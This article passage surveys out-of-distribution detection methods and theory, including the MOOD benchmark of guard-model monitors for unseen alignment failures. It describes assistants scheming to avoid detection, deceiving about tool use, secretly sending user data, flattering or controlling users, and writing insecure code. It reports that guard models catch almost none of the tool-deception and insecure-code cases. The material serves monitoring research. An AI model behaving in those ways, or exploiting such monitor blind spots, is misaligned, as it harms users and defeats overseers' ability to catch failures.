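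A second score looks inside the network. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, called activations. Developers take the activations z from a late layer, and compute their mean μ over the inside examples and their covariance Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

s(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

This score measures distance in units of the data's normal spread. If one activation typically varies by 10 and another, unrelated one by 1, a departure of 5 adds 0.25 to the score for the first and 25 for the second. When the data has categories, detectors often measure the distance to the nearest category's mean.

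For text, a detector can use perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 5 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Developers train the model on examples from inside the deployment envelope, so that it predicts similar texts well and unfamiliar ones badly.

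Perplexity estimates how probable an input is among the inside examples. Valdenegro-Toro calls such estimates the best possible method in theory, though hard to carry out. Li and colleagues disagree even about the theory, arguing that a detector should measure how much more probable the input is under some other source. In their example, familiar inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and unfamiliar ones are numbers scattered around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers scores −2 and 2 as equally odd, although −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar. The resulting AUROC is about 0.86. A cruder score that rises with the number reaches 0.92, but choosing it requires knowing that the unfamiliar numbers tend to be higher.

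The last of the four scores, ensemble disagreement, needs several models. Developers train k models on the same examples from different random starting points and measure how far their outputs spread:

s(x) = √((1/k) Σᵢ (Sᵢ(x) − S̄(x))²),

where Sᵢ(x) is the output of model i and S̄(x) is the average. The inside examples pin down the outputs for similar inputs, so the models should agree there, and elsewhere each should extrapolate in its own way. Some detectors use the highest output of any member instead of the spread.

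### Distinctions that training erases

A network can learn to sort pictures into airplanes, cats and trucks without learning the features that distinguish cats from dogs. Li and colleagues trained a network on those three classes and then showed it dogs. Using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The dogs' activations overlapped heavily with the cats'.

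Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove a general version of this. They describe training as minimizing

I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where z is the network's internal representation of the input x, y is what the network learns to predict, and β sets the balance between the two terms. I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalizes the network for storing information and the second rewards it for predicting well. Now suppose that x has two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and that y depends only on x₁. Anything that z retains about x₂ raises the penalty without improving the prediction, so the best representation has I(x₂; z) = 0. No score computed from z can then react to a change in x₂. In one of their cases, a network that had learned from unlabeled photographs of faces responded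 little to mouths and eyebrows, and a detector built on it failed to recognize new facial expressions.

This matters especially for systems with a narrow envelope, because more features are constant inside it and training can discard them. If every training image is an X-ray, being an X-ray never helps the network tell one disease from another, so training removes the feature that marks the edge of the envelope. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors built on models of medical images missed 53% of pictures of handwritten digits at a threshold that rejected 5% of familiar images, even though anyone can tell a digit from a medical scan.

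The theorem describes perfect compression, and real networks discard less. Yang and colleagues started from a network with general training on ImageNet and trained it further on narrow datasets. It missed about 39% of images from outside the narrow subject, which is bad but far from total blindness. When they used a general image model without any further training, the miss rate fell to 0.9%. That model, however, missed about 80% of new categories within the subject. They therefore recommend using the general model to check the subject and the specialized one to check the category. (Discarded features also matter for agents: one trained on the video game CoinRun does not represent the coin that it was meant to collect.)

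Even when a network keeps the features that mark an unfamiliar input, a detector can't tell which features those are from examples inside the envelope alone. Li and colleagues used outside examples to find the most informative directions in the activations, and restricting the Mahalanobis distance to those directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one collection of outside images made detection worse on others. Scores based on activations also depend on the network's design. *CORE* (2026) reports that they vary more between convolutional networks and transformers than any other type of score does.

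### Odd words in a long conversation

Perplexity averages over the whole text, so a few very unlikely tokens hardly change it. Take a conversation of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one in 5, which gives a perplexity of 5. If four of the tokens instead have a probability of one in 1,000, perplexity rises only to about 5.6, and ordinary conversations easily differ by that much. If half of the tokens instead have a probability of one in 20, perplexity doubles to 10, even though none of those tokens is remarkable by itself.

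Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, found both patterns. Perplexity worked well on gushing flattery, where unusual words run through the whole response. It failed on conversations in which an assistant misused its tools. In one, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls its mortgage calculator. Almost every token is ordinary, and the few that reveal the mistake barely change the average. A detector that looked only at the oddest token instead might flag every rare surname or typing error.

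### Ensembles that err together

If every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, a detector that relies on their disagreement will miss it. Language models often share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On the wider range of questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli that nine leading models, used as a panel of judges, provide only about as much independent information as two votes.

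Those studies compared different models. The members of an ensemble usually share a design and all of their training data, so they probably overlap more. Adding examples from inside the envelope may make this worse, because it pulls the members closer together even on inputs that the examples do not cover. Li and colleagues found that detection with a related method got worse as the training set grew.

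Disagreement also has to give developers information that confidence doesn't. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) simulated human review of a fixed number of cases. Choosing the cases by disagreement caught fewer errors than choosing them by entropy, which measures how evenly the ensemble's averaged prediction is spread over the categories.

### Detectors for novelty that somebody expected

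Each score detects some departures from the inside examples and misses others. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) was an early measurement of how much this matters. Most earlier research had tested detectors only on pictures of new categories. The paper kept ImageNet as the familiar data and added four other kinds of shift: pictures altered to fool the classifier, computer-generated pictures, pictures degraded by blur, noise or snow, and pictures showing two known categories at once.

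The table gives AUROC in percent for some of the detectors, all applied to the same vision transformer. An AUROC of 50 is no better than chance. ViM combines activations with class outputs. The combined detector models several scores jointly and flags inputs whose scores form an unusual pattern.

| Kind of shift | Maximum class probability | Mahalanobis, all layers | ViM | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
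| New categories | 90.6 | 89.2 | 95.8 | 95.0 |
| Altered to fool the classifier | 58.5 | 85.6 | 56.9 | 82.7 |
| Computer-generated | 64.8 | 72.5 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| Degraded | 78.6 | 95.6 | 79.8 | 92.8 |
| Two categories at once | 71.9 | 26.1 | 68.5 | 73.3 |

ViM was nearly the best detector on new categories but little better than chance on deliberately altered pictures. The Mahalanobis distance did far worse than chance on pictures with two categories, so it tended to score them as more familiar than ordinary pictures. Guille-Escuret and colleagues concluded that detectors are reliable only on the kinds of unfamiliar input that their designers anticipated. On this network, combining scores raised the average over the five shifts to 84.4, from 77.6 for the best single score. On an older network design, the best combination gained only two points. The combinations also used existing scores,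 so there may be shifts that none of those scores detects.

Developers might instead train a detector on examples of inputs from outside the envelope. Valdenegro-Toro advises against this unless they know in advance which outside inputs will turn up, because the detector learns to recognize those examples and not the endless variety of other outside inputs. For example, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines, and a third category, "something else", which they filled with cups and skyscrapers. It put bottles and cans into the third category, but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

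Another approach is to predict the model's errors directly instead of detecting unfamiliar inputs. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, tested this on a recommender that predicts film ratings. Doku trained a simple classifier to predict which of the recommender's errors on the training ratings were in the largest 5%. The classifier's AUC was 0.711 on those ratings and 0.624 on ratings from a later period, so it lost about 40% of its advantage over chance. Errors that large rose from 5% of predictions on the training ratings to 14% on the later ones.

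Not all of this decline is due to time. The comparison is also between ratings that the recommender had already fitted and ratings that it had not, and the AUC fell by a similar amount when the test ratings came from new users or concerned new films. In all three cases, a developer who checked the error predictor on the training data would overestimate how well it works.

Doku also let the recommender abstain when it had little data about the user or the film. On the later ratings, abstaining on the quarter of cases with the least data slightly raised the average error on the rest, because people's tastes had changed even where data was plentiful. Resetting the threshold on recent ratings did not help, because a new threshold changes how many inputs the detector rejects but adds no information to the score. Disagreement among five recommenders worked best, even though they shared many errors.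 Abstaining on the quarter of cases where they disagreed most cut the average error by about 2%.

### Guard models and the MOOD benchmark

Developers of language models rely mainly on detectors called guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. A guard model is a separate classifier that judges whether a language model's inputs and outputs are safe. It learns from conversations that people or other models have labeled safe or unsafe, so its training covers the failures that somebody has already thought of.

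Outsiders can't easily test how guard models handle unforeseen failures, because a failure that looks new may already be in the huge datasets companies trained them on. Still, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports one sign of trouble, which is that the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on public test prompts to 33.8% on new ones.

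For their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), Feng and colleagues got around the problem by training guard models themselves and deciding what to leave out of the training data. They trained the models on 85,164 conversations. They took the users' prompts from an existing collection, had a language model write responses of varying harmfulness, and had another model judge how harmful the responses were. They then tested the guard models on seven types of failure that the training set excluded. Holding out whole types like this is also a general way to test detectors.

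Four of the types involve unusual requests. In jailbreaks, users disguise a harmful request, for instance by writing it in code. In two kinds of tool deception, the assistant pretends that a missing or failed tool worked, or secretly uses a tool, perhaps to send a user's data to someone else. In the fourth type, the assistant writes code with security holes. The other three types pair ordinary requests with unusual responses. The assistant may plan to avoid detection (scheming), flatter the user extravagantly, or try to control the user's decisions.

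An automatic judge searched samples of the training set for the seven types of failure. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those flags were mistakes. The underlying language models had certainly been trained earlier on internet text about many such failures, so "unseen" means absent from the safety training. Feng and colleagues argue that this fairly imitates real failures, since models acquire most of their safety behavior during safety training.

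The researchers then combined each guard model with detectors of unfamiliarity, by adding the scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x).

They chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce recall on familiar failures, so they did not tune it to unseen failures. They set every threshold to flag 1% of safe, familiar conversations. The table gives recall in percent for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters (numbers set by training).

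| Type of failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Tool deception, missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
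| Tool deception, secret use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Average of the seven unseen types | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The published averages are higher, 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both detectors, because they include familiar failures as an eighth test set. With either average, the guard model missed far more of the failures left out of its training than of the familiar ones, and adding the detectors closed only a small part of that gap.

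The averages also combine very different results. Average recall on the first four unseen types rose from 54% to 68% with both detectors, but recall on tool deception and insecure code stayed close to zero. None of the methods Feng and colleagues tried reached 20% on any of these three types. The best result was 14.7% on secret tool use, from a general model that rated conversations against written principles, but that method did much worse than the guard model overall.

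The activations of a larger guard model that Feng and colleagues examined suggest why. Familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Flattery and controlling responses fell along the same line, so the model could partly place them, and the Mahalanobis distance added little. Tool deception and insecure code lay farther from the line, and the Mahalanobis distance brought its largest relative gains on them. The absolute gains were still tiny, such as the model's rise from 0.0% to 3.2% on insecure code. Feng and colleagues think the model had lost distinctions that its training did not require, much as the airplane, cat and truck network merged dogs with cats.

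An ensemble of five guard models averaged 29.5% on the seven types, slightly below a single guard model, because the members' outputs were highly correlated.

### Unfamiliar but harmless

Feng and colleagues also translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, which the safety training did not include. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added, the monitor flagged 10.9%, and with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. At the garage, a detector like the last one would reject nearly every booking from a Swahili speaker.

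After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the examples that define the familiar region, the monitor flagged only 7.6% of such conversations, and its recall on the seven failure types did not fall. Developers can therefore fix this kind of false alarm quickly once someone notices it and confirms that the conversations are harmless. But they have to do this for each new language, topic or format, and until they do, the affected users get the fallback.

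Adding Swahili examples may also let harmful Swahili conversations go undetected. It makes all Swahili conversations look more familiar, including harmful ones, and the guard model has had no training on harm in Swahili. The unchanged recall doesn't rule this out, because the failure tests were not in Swahili.

### Larger models and more varied training

Bigger guard models had higher recall. In Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, average recall on the seven unseen types was 21.5% with 1.5 billion parameters, 24.0% with 7 billion and 28.5% with 32 billion. The smallest guard model with both unfamiliarity detectors reached 29.9%, so adding the detectors raised recall slightly more than making the guard model about 20 times larger.

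The trend was less clear for Gemma 2. Between 9 and 27 billion parameters, the guard model alone improved only slightly, and average recall with both detectors fell from 39.2% to 33.3%. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit the largest model. All of these models date from 2024, so MOOD doesn't show how much better a guard model built on a current leading model would be. Size had almost no effect in *AgentHazard* (2026), which tested released guard models on harmful computer tasks split into innocent-looking steps. Three versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, flagged only 15% to 17% of the tasks, even when given all the steps. The study suggests that the guard models' training data limited them more than their size did.

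More varied training raised recall more than the unfamiliarity detectors did. When Feng and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B guard models on six of the seven unseen types and tested them on the seventh, average recall rose from 31% to 52%. But some of the types resemble each other, most obviously the two kinds of tool deception, so part of the gain came from training on a type similar to the one tested.

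To separate the effect of variety from that of resemblance, the researchers also trained guard models on only one extra type each, and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it. If a single model trained on all six types does better than this pool, it must have learned something from the variety itself. The single model did much better on scheming (82% against 58%) and secret tool use (41% against 24%), but worse on jailbreaks, and the two were close on the other types. The comparison slightly favors the pool, because six detectors that each flag 1% of safe conversations may together flag up to 6%. Even so, a guard model trained on all six other types caught only 1.9% of insecure code. Adding failure types to the training set may therefore greatly improve detection of the next unforeseen failure or barely change it, and developers can't tell which in advance.

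### A million conversations

Unforeseen failures may be so rare that even a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 100 of which contain an unforeseen failure, and its monitor has a recall of 45%, close to the published average for the best combination in MOOD. The monitor would catch about 45 of the failures and wrongly flag about 10,000 other conversations.

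| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen failures | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Harmless conversations | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The monitor catches 45 failures and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 220 is real. At its average detection rate for unseen types alone, it would catch 39. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flagged conversation, reviewing them all takes more than 800 hours. Reading flagged conversations is still a large improvement on reading conversations at random, where one in 10,000 would contain a failure. Whether the monitor is worth using depends on how much harm each failure does, and on whether a flag only sends the conversation to a reviewer or also cuts the user off.

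A stricter threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would reduce the false alarms to about 5,000. But at that rate, the best combination's average recall in MOOD, counting familiar failures, was only about two points higher than the guard model's alone, so most of the benefit of the added detectors was gone. For half of the flags to be real at 45% recall, the service would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0045%, more than 200 times lower than in the example.

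The example is also optimistic because it assumes that all the harmless conversations resemble those the developers used to set the threshold. If 1% of the harmless conversations were in a language new to the detector, and the detector flagged them as often as the Mahalanobis monitor flagged Swahili, they would add nearly 10,000 false alarms.

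## What can be learned about the outside from inside examples alone

The guard models in MOOD missed most of the failures that their training had left out. Better methods might catch more, but it is not obvious that any method can learn to recognize the outside from inside examples alone. Learning theorists have worked on this for decades. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1984 remark by Leslie Valiant, who introduced the standard mathematical model of learning from examples. He said that we can reasonably discuss the distribution of elephants' attributes but might prefer not to discuss the distribution of non-elephants' attributes.

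### The learning problem

A learner receives n examples from an inside distribution D_in, such as the garage's ordinary bookings, and returns a detector that accepts or rejects every possible input. In use, a share o of the inputs comes from an outside distribution D_out, from which the learner has seen nothing. If a is the false-alarm rate on inside inputs and m is the miss rate on outside ones, the detector's overall error rate is

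R = (1 − o)a + om.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines when a learner can make this rate small. It calls a combination of an inside and an outside distribution a domain. The learner is given a set of possible domains, but not which of them it faces. Detection is learnable over that set if a single algorithm gets as close as we like to the best available detector in every domain in the set, once n is large enough. Learnability therefore depends on the set of domains, and enlarging the set can make learning harder but never easier.

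The definition makes detection easier by assuming that the training examples come from the same distribution as the in-scope inputs the detector receives in use. The theory therefore no longer applies to a garage that starts to service hydrogen vans.

Ordinary classification is easier because the learner gets labeled examples of both kinds, in the proportions it will meet later. Its error on the examples then estimates its error in use. If the candidate rules have a finite VC dimension, enough examples make this estimate reliable for all of them at once, whatever the distribution, so the learner can choose any rule that fits the examples. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. For straight lines dividing a plane, it is three.

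With inside examples alone, the learner can still estimate a but not m. A detector that accepts everything fits the examples perfectly.

### One sample, many possible outsides

Suppose the garage's callers make 300 kinds of request. Of these, 200 are in scope and equally common, and 100 are out of scope and equally common. The learner has all this information except which kinds are in scope. It is given 100 in-scope requests, which cover at most 100 kinds, so at least 200 kinds remain unseen. The 100 out-of-scope kinds are among them, but any choice of 100 unseen kinds fits the examples equally well.

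If the detector accepts a fraction q of the unseen kinds, then on average over those possibilities

m = q and a ≥ (1 − q)/2.

To get its miss rate down to 10%, the detector has to reject at least 45% of legitimate requests. More examples would solve this case, but for any number of examples N, the same difficulty arises when there are 3N kinds of request.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses this construction to prove a no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem applies when, for arbitrarily large sets of inputs, the possible domains include every way of dividing the set into inside and outside, with any probabilities on the inputs. No learner with a fixed number of examples can then guarantee an expected error rate below the smaller of o and (1 − o)/2 for every domain. If 2% of the garage's calls are out of scope, that limit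 is 2%, which is also the error rate of a detector that accepts every call.

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) calls the general problem of detecting outside inputs ill-posed because no detector is best against every possible outside. It substitutes the task of finding the region where inside inputs can occur at all and rejecting everything beyond it. This gives the learner a definite target, although it still has to infer the region from a finite sample.

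### Overlap and narrow gaps

Some inputs can come from either inside or outside the envelope. Suppose the words "It's making that noise again, can you help?" account for 1% of in-scope calls and 10% of out-of-scope ones. If 2% of calls are out of scope, then 100,000 calls include 980 in-scope calls with these words and 200 out-of-scope ones, so the detector should accept them. If 20% are out of scope, there are 800 in-scope calls with these words and 2,000 out-of-scope ones, so it should reject them. The in-scope examples look the same in both cases, so they can't show which decision is right.

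Fang and colleagues prove that such overlaps make detection unlearnable over the set of all domains, unless the learner has only one detector to choose from. A similar impossibility holds when detectors are judged by AUROC, which does not depend on o.

Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable even when the deployment envelope is defined so that every input is clearly in or out. Their theorem covers any collection of detectors with a finite VC dimension, provided that some detector in it accepts infinitely many inputs and that every input is rejected by some detector. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension would normally guarantee that a classifier can be learned.

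For a standard type of neural network, they find that detection is learnable across all domains where inside and outside don't overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of texts of limited length is finite, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^940 texts of 200 tokens. A guarantee that covers every way of dividing them into inside and outside would require an impossibly large sample.

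Garov and Chaudhuri strengthen the result by removing all limits on the detector and letting the learner decide how many examples to collect. Their proof uses inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outside inputs, if there are any in this range, all sit in a gap of width w where no inside inputs occur. When there is no gap, n examples all miss a given interval of that width with probability

(1 − w)ⁿ.

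For 1,000 examples and an interval one millionth wide, the chance that no example falls in the interval is 99.9%. The learner therefore gets almost the same data whether or not the gap exists, and wherever it is. The detector has to accept most of the line to avoid rejecting most inside inputs, and some of the possible gaps lie in the part it accepts. Collecting more examples doesn't help, because the gap could be narrower still.

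The resulting limit on the guaranteed error rate is o(1 − o), which is 1.96% when 2% of inputs come from outside. The example also disproved an earlier conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a class of detectors has a finite VC dimension and includes a nearly perfect detector for each domain. The class in the example has a VC dimension of 1.

Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection can be learned. Suppose there are finitely many possible inside distributions and the inputs lie in a bounded region. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each inside distribution, a single detector performs nearly as well as possible against every outside distribution that might accompany it. Another positive result assumes that a perfect detector is available and that known limits on the density of inputs prevent outside inputs from concentrating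 in a tiny gap. Any gap too narrow for the examples to reveal then contains too few outside inputs to matter.

### Accepting only what must be inside

Garov and Chaudhuri propose a cautious rule for choosing a detector. Given a sample S, the detector accepts an input x only if every domain consistent with S contains x. This detector never misses an outside input, as long as the true domain is among those the learner considered. It remains uncertain whether its false-alarm rate falls as examples accumulate.

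Suppose the inputs are numbers and the inside is known to be a single interval. The detector accepts everything between the smallest and largest examples. It wrongly rejects the ends of the interval beyond them, but these ends shrink as the sample grows.

In two dimensions, the natural counterpart of an interval is a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The detector then accepts the polygon that a rubber band would form around the examples. If the inside inputs lie on the edge of a circular disk, the polygon meets that edge only at the examples themselves, so the detector rejects nearly every new in-scope input, no matter how many examples it has seen. Garov and Chaudhuri avoid this by assuming that the inside distribution has a density, which means that an edge, having zero area, has zero probability.

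They also distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Detection is uniformly learnable if the developer can calculate in advance, from the desired accuracy and confidence, how many examples will be enough for every possible domain. It is non-uniformly learnable if no such number exists but the learner can still decide when to stop. With the cautious rule, the garage could test its detector on fresh bookings and keep collecting more until false alarms became rare enough, but it could not know beforehand how many bookings it would need.

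The main results for inputs described by several numbers are as follows.

| What the developer knows in advance | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Inside and outside do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the inside region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and either the inside or the outside density changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | Yes | Yes, if the inside region has a known maximum size |
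| No overlap, and the inside region is convex | No | No |
| No overlap, the inside region is convex, and the inside distribution has a density | Yes | No, even if the region has a known maximum size |

### Counting examples across a guaranteed gap

The guaranteed gap gives the simplest detector in the table, which accepts an input if it lies within τ of some example and rejects it otherwise. Every outside input is more than τ from every inside one, so the miss rate is zero. The only errors are false alarms on inside inputs that are more than τ from every example.

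Take τ = 0.1 and suppose that inside inputs fill a unit cube evenly, with d numbers between 0 and 1 describing each input. Measure the distance between two inputs by the largest difference in any one number, which is called the maximum norm. Now divide the cube into cells with sides of 0.1. Two inputs in the same cell are at most 0.1 apart, so one example in a cell makes the detector accept the whole cell. The number of cells is

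(1/τ)ᵈ = 10ᵈ.

One dimension has 10 cells, and ten dimensions have 10^10, or ten billion. Since examples arrive at random, some cells will get several before others get any. By this argument, the learner needs about 44 examples in one dimension and 46 billion in ten to guarantee an expected false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

Perfectly spaced examples would reduce these numbers, because each example covers a cube with sides of 0.2. Five would cover the line, and about 9.8 million would cover the ten-dimensional cube. Even then, a million examples would cover only about 10% of the cube, so the detector would reject at least about 90% of in-scope inputs. With straight-line distance, the cells in Garov and Chaudhuri's proof have sides of τ/√d, which raises the number of cells in ten dimensions to about 10^15.

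The inside examples do not determine τ. If the real gap is 0.05 and the developer assumes 0.1, the detector may accept outside inputs whose distance from an inside example is between 0.05 and 0.1. A test on fresh inside inputs would not reveal the mistake, because it measures only false alarms.

The choice of distance measure also matters. The activations of the network that learned airplanes, cats and trucks did not usefully separate dogs from cats. At the garage, a booking that mentions soft brakes may differ from an ordinary one by only a few words.

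The other positive results need similar information, such as the shape of the inside region, a limit on how abruptly a density can change, or a restricted set of possibilities for what lies outside. A developer has to generalize from familiar cases to a claim about how unseen cases will differ, and the guarantee holds only if that claim is true.

### What extra information buys

Suppose the inside is everything on one side of an unknown straight line in a plane. The line is easy to learn from labeled examples on both sides, but Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) note in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* that it is unlearnable from inside examples alone in the worst case. For instance, if all the examples lie on a circle, a line can separate any other point on the circle from all of them, so every unseen point on the circle might be outside.

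Lee and colleagues then give the learner a second, unlabeled sample from a reference distribution, which might consist of calls to other garages. They assume that any region rare in the reference sample is also rare in real use. For example, if half of the reference calls resemble the garage's own traffic, a type of call that makes up 0.1% of the reference sample can make up at most 0.2% of the garage's calls.

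Under this assumption, every collection of rules with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) also gives an error bound for detectors trained with unlabeled data from deployment. But if a new vehicle recall prompts many calls unlike any in the reference sample, the assumption fails and Lee and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds.

Ben-David and colleagues study a learner that has to choose one of the candidate rules as its detector. Suppose the garage handles bookings, cancellations and exactly one of 1,000 other services, and the examples contain only bookings and cancellations. Accepting just those two would be safe, but no candidate rule does that. The learner can instead pick the third service at random, so any particular out-of-scope service has only a one-in-1,000 chance of being accepted. But if that service is picked, the detector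 will accept every request for it.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that such learners can succeed exactly when a general version of this strategy is available and the VC dimension is finite. For some collections of rules, only a learner that makes random choices can succeed.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a related problem about false outputs in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. An unknown set K contains all true statements, and a detector reads members of K one after another. It must eventually decide correctly whether everything a language model can output belongs to K. The paper proves that this is possible only if a learner could eventually identify K itself from the same examples.

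Even simple collections of possible sets fail this test. Suppose that K is either all the whole numbers or the whole numbers up to some limit, and that the model can output any whole number. After seeing the numbers up to 1,000, the detector cannot tell whether K ends there, which would mean the model sometimes errs, or continues forever, which would mean it never does. The same is true after any later number. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) gives the broader example that no learner can identify every regular language, meaning every set of strings that a program with a fixed amount of memory can recognize.

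Karbasi and colleagues show that the detector can succeed for every countable collection if it also receives false statements labeled as false. They contrast this with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's earlier theorem that a generator can learn to produce new members of K from true examples alone, for every countable collection of infinite sets. The generator can restrict its output to a safe part of K, while the detector has to judge whatever the model outputs. In this idealized setting, producing correct statements is easier to learn than detecting incorrect ones, though neither result bounds the number of examples the learner needs.

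### Worst cases and ordinary data

"Not learnable" means that every method fails in at least one of the possible domains. A method may still work in most of them, including the one a developer faces. ViM did well on new image categories, although no theorem guarantees such a result for every possible outside.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest two explanations for successes of this kind. Natural data may have helpful properties, such as wide gaps, and benchmarks may represent average cases rather than worst cases. They acknowledge that their positive theorems do not fully explain how well detectors do in practice, and propose studying average performance over domains instead.

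Natural data may also vary along fewer dimensions than are used to describe it. If the in-scope inputs in the ten-dimensional cube differed in only two of the ten numbers, the detector would need examples to fill 100 cells instead of ten billion.

The impossibility theorems also don't show that detecting unfamiliar inputs is harder than behaving well on them, because neither problem has a general solution. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the second problem as unsolvable without assumptions about the task.

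How closely a deployment resembles the worst case depends partly on who provides the inputs. The garage's callers don't choose their words to get past its detector, so it may do far better on their calls than it would in the theorems' worst case. But people who write jailbreaks search for inputs that a detector wrongly accepts, and they can keep trying until they find one.

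## Is detecting a bad input easier than handling it correctly?

Detecting a bad input seems easier than handling it correctly, since a detector can reject the garage's brake question without knowing anything about brakes. Two bodies of theory compare the tasks directly, and their results seem to conflict. In one, detecting a slightly altered input is provably nearly as hard as labeling it correctly. In the other, a learner allowed to abstain can provably cope with changes that would defeat any learner that must always answer. The two make different assumptions about what can change and what information the learner has.

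### Detection at twice the distance

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model err. For example, changes too small to notice can make a classifier label a picture of a cat as a truck. Classifiers that get such pictures right have proved very hard to build, so many researchers tried to detect the alteration instead. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed that detection is not much easier.

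The proof compares a classifier f, which always outputs a label, with a detector g, which outputs either a label or a rejection, written ⊥. Let y be the correct label of an original input x, and let d(x, x̂) be the distance between x and an altered version x̂. The classifier is robust on x at distance ε if

f(x̂) = y for every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

The detector is robust on x at distance ε if

g(x) = y, and g(x̂) is either y or ⊥ for every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

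The detector may reject any altered input, but it must label the original correctly, so it can't succeed by rejecting everything. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which a classifier or detector is robust.

Tramèr proves that anyone who has a detector with a given robust accuracy at distance ε can build a classifier with at least the same robust accuracy at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier works as follows.

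1. Run g on x̂. If g outputs a label, use it.
2. If g rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for some x′ that g accepts, and use the label of x′.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose g is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If g labels x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If g rejects x̂, the search is sure to succeed, since x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts it. The search may come across a different input x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

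d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is also within ε of x, and the only label g can give it is y. The classifier therefore labels x̂ correctly in every case.

The search makes this classifier too slow to be practical. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 3,072 color values. If each value can move up to four steps either way, one picture has about 10^2931 altered versions, and no known method is guaranteed to find an accepted one quickly.

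Coding theory contains the same argument. Suppose a sender transmits either 000 or 111, and noise flips some of the digits. After one or two flips, the receiver can tell that something went wrong, because the result is neither codeword. To correct the error, the receiver picks the nearer codeword, which works after one flip but not after two. The code therefore detects twice as many errors as it can correct, just as the detector covers twice the distance that the classifier does.

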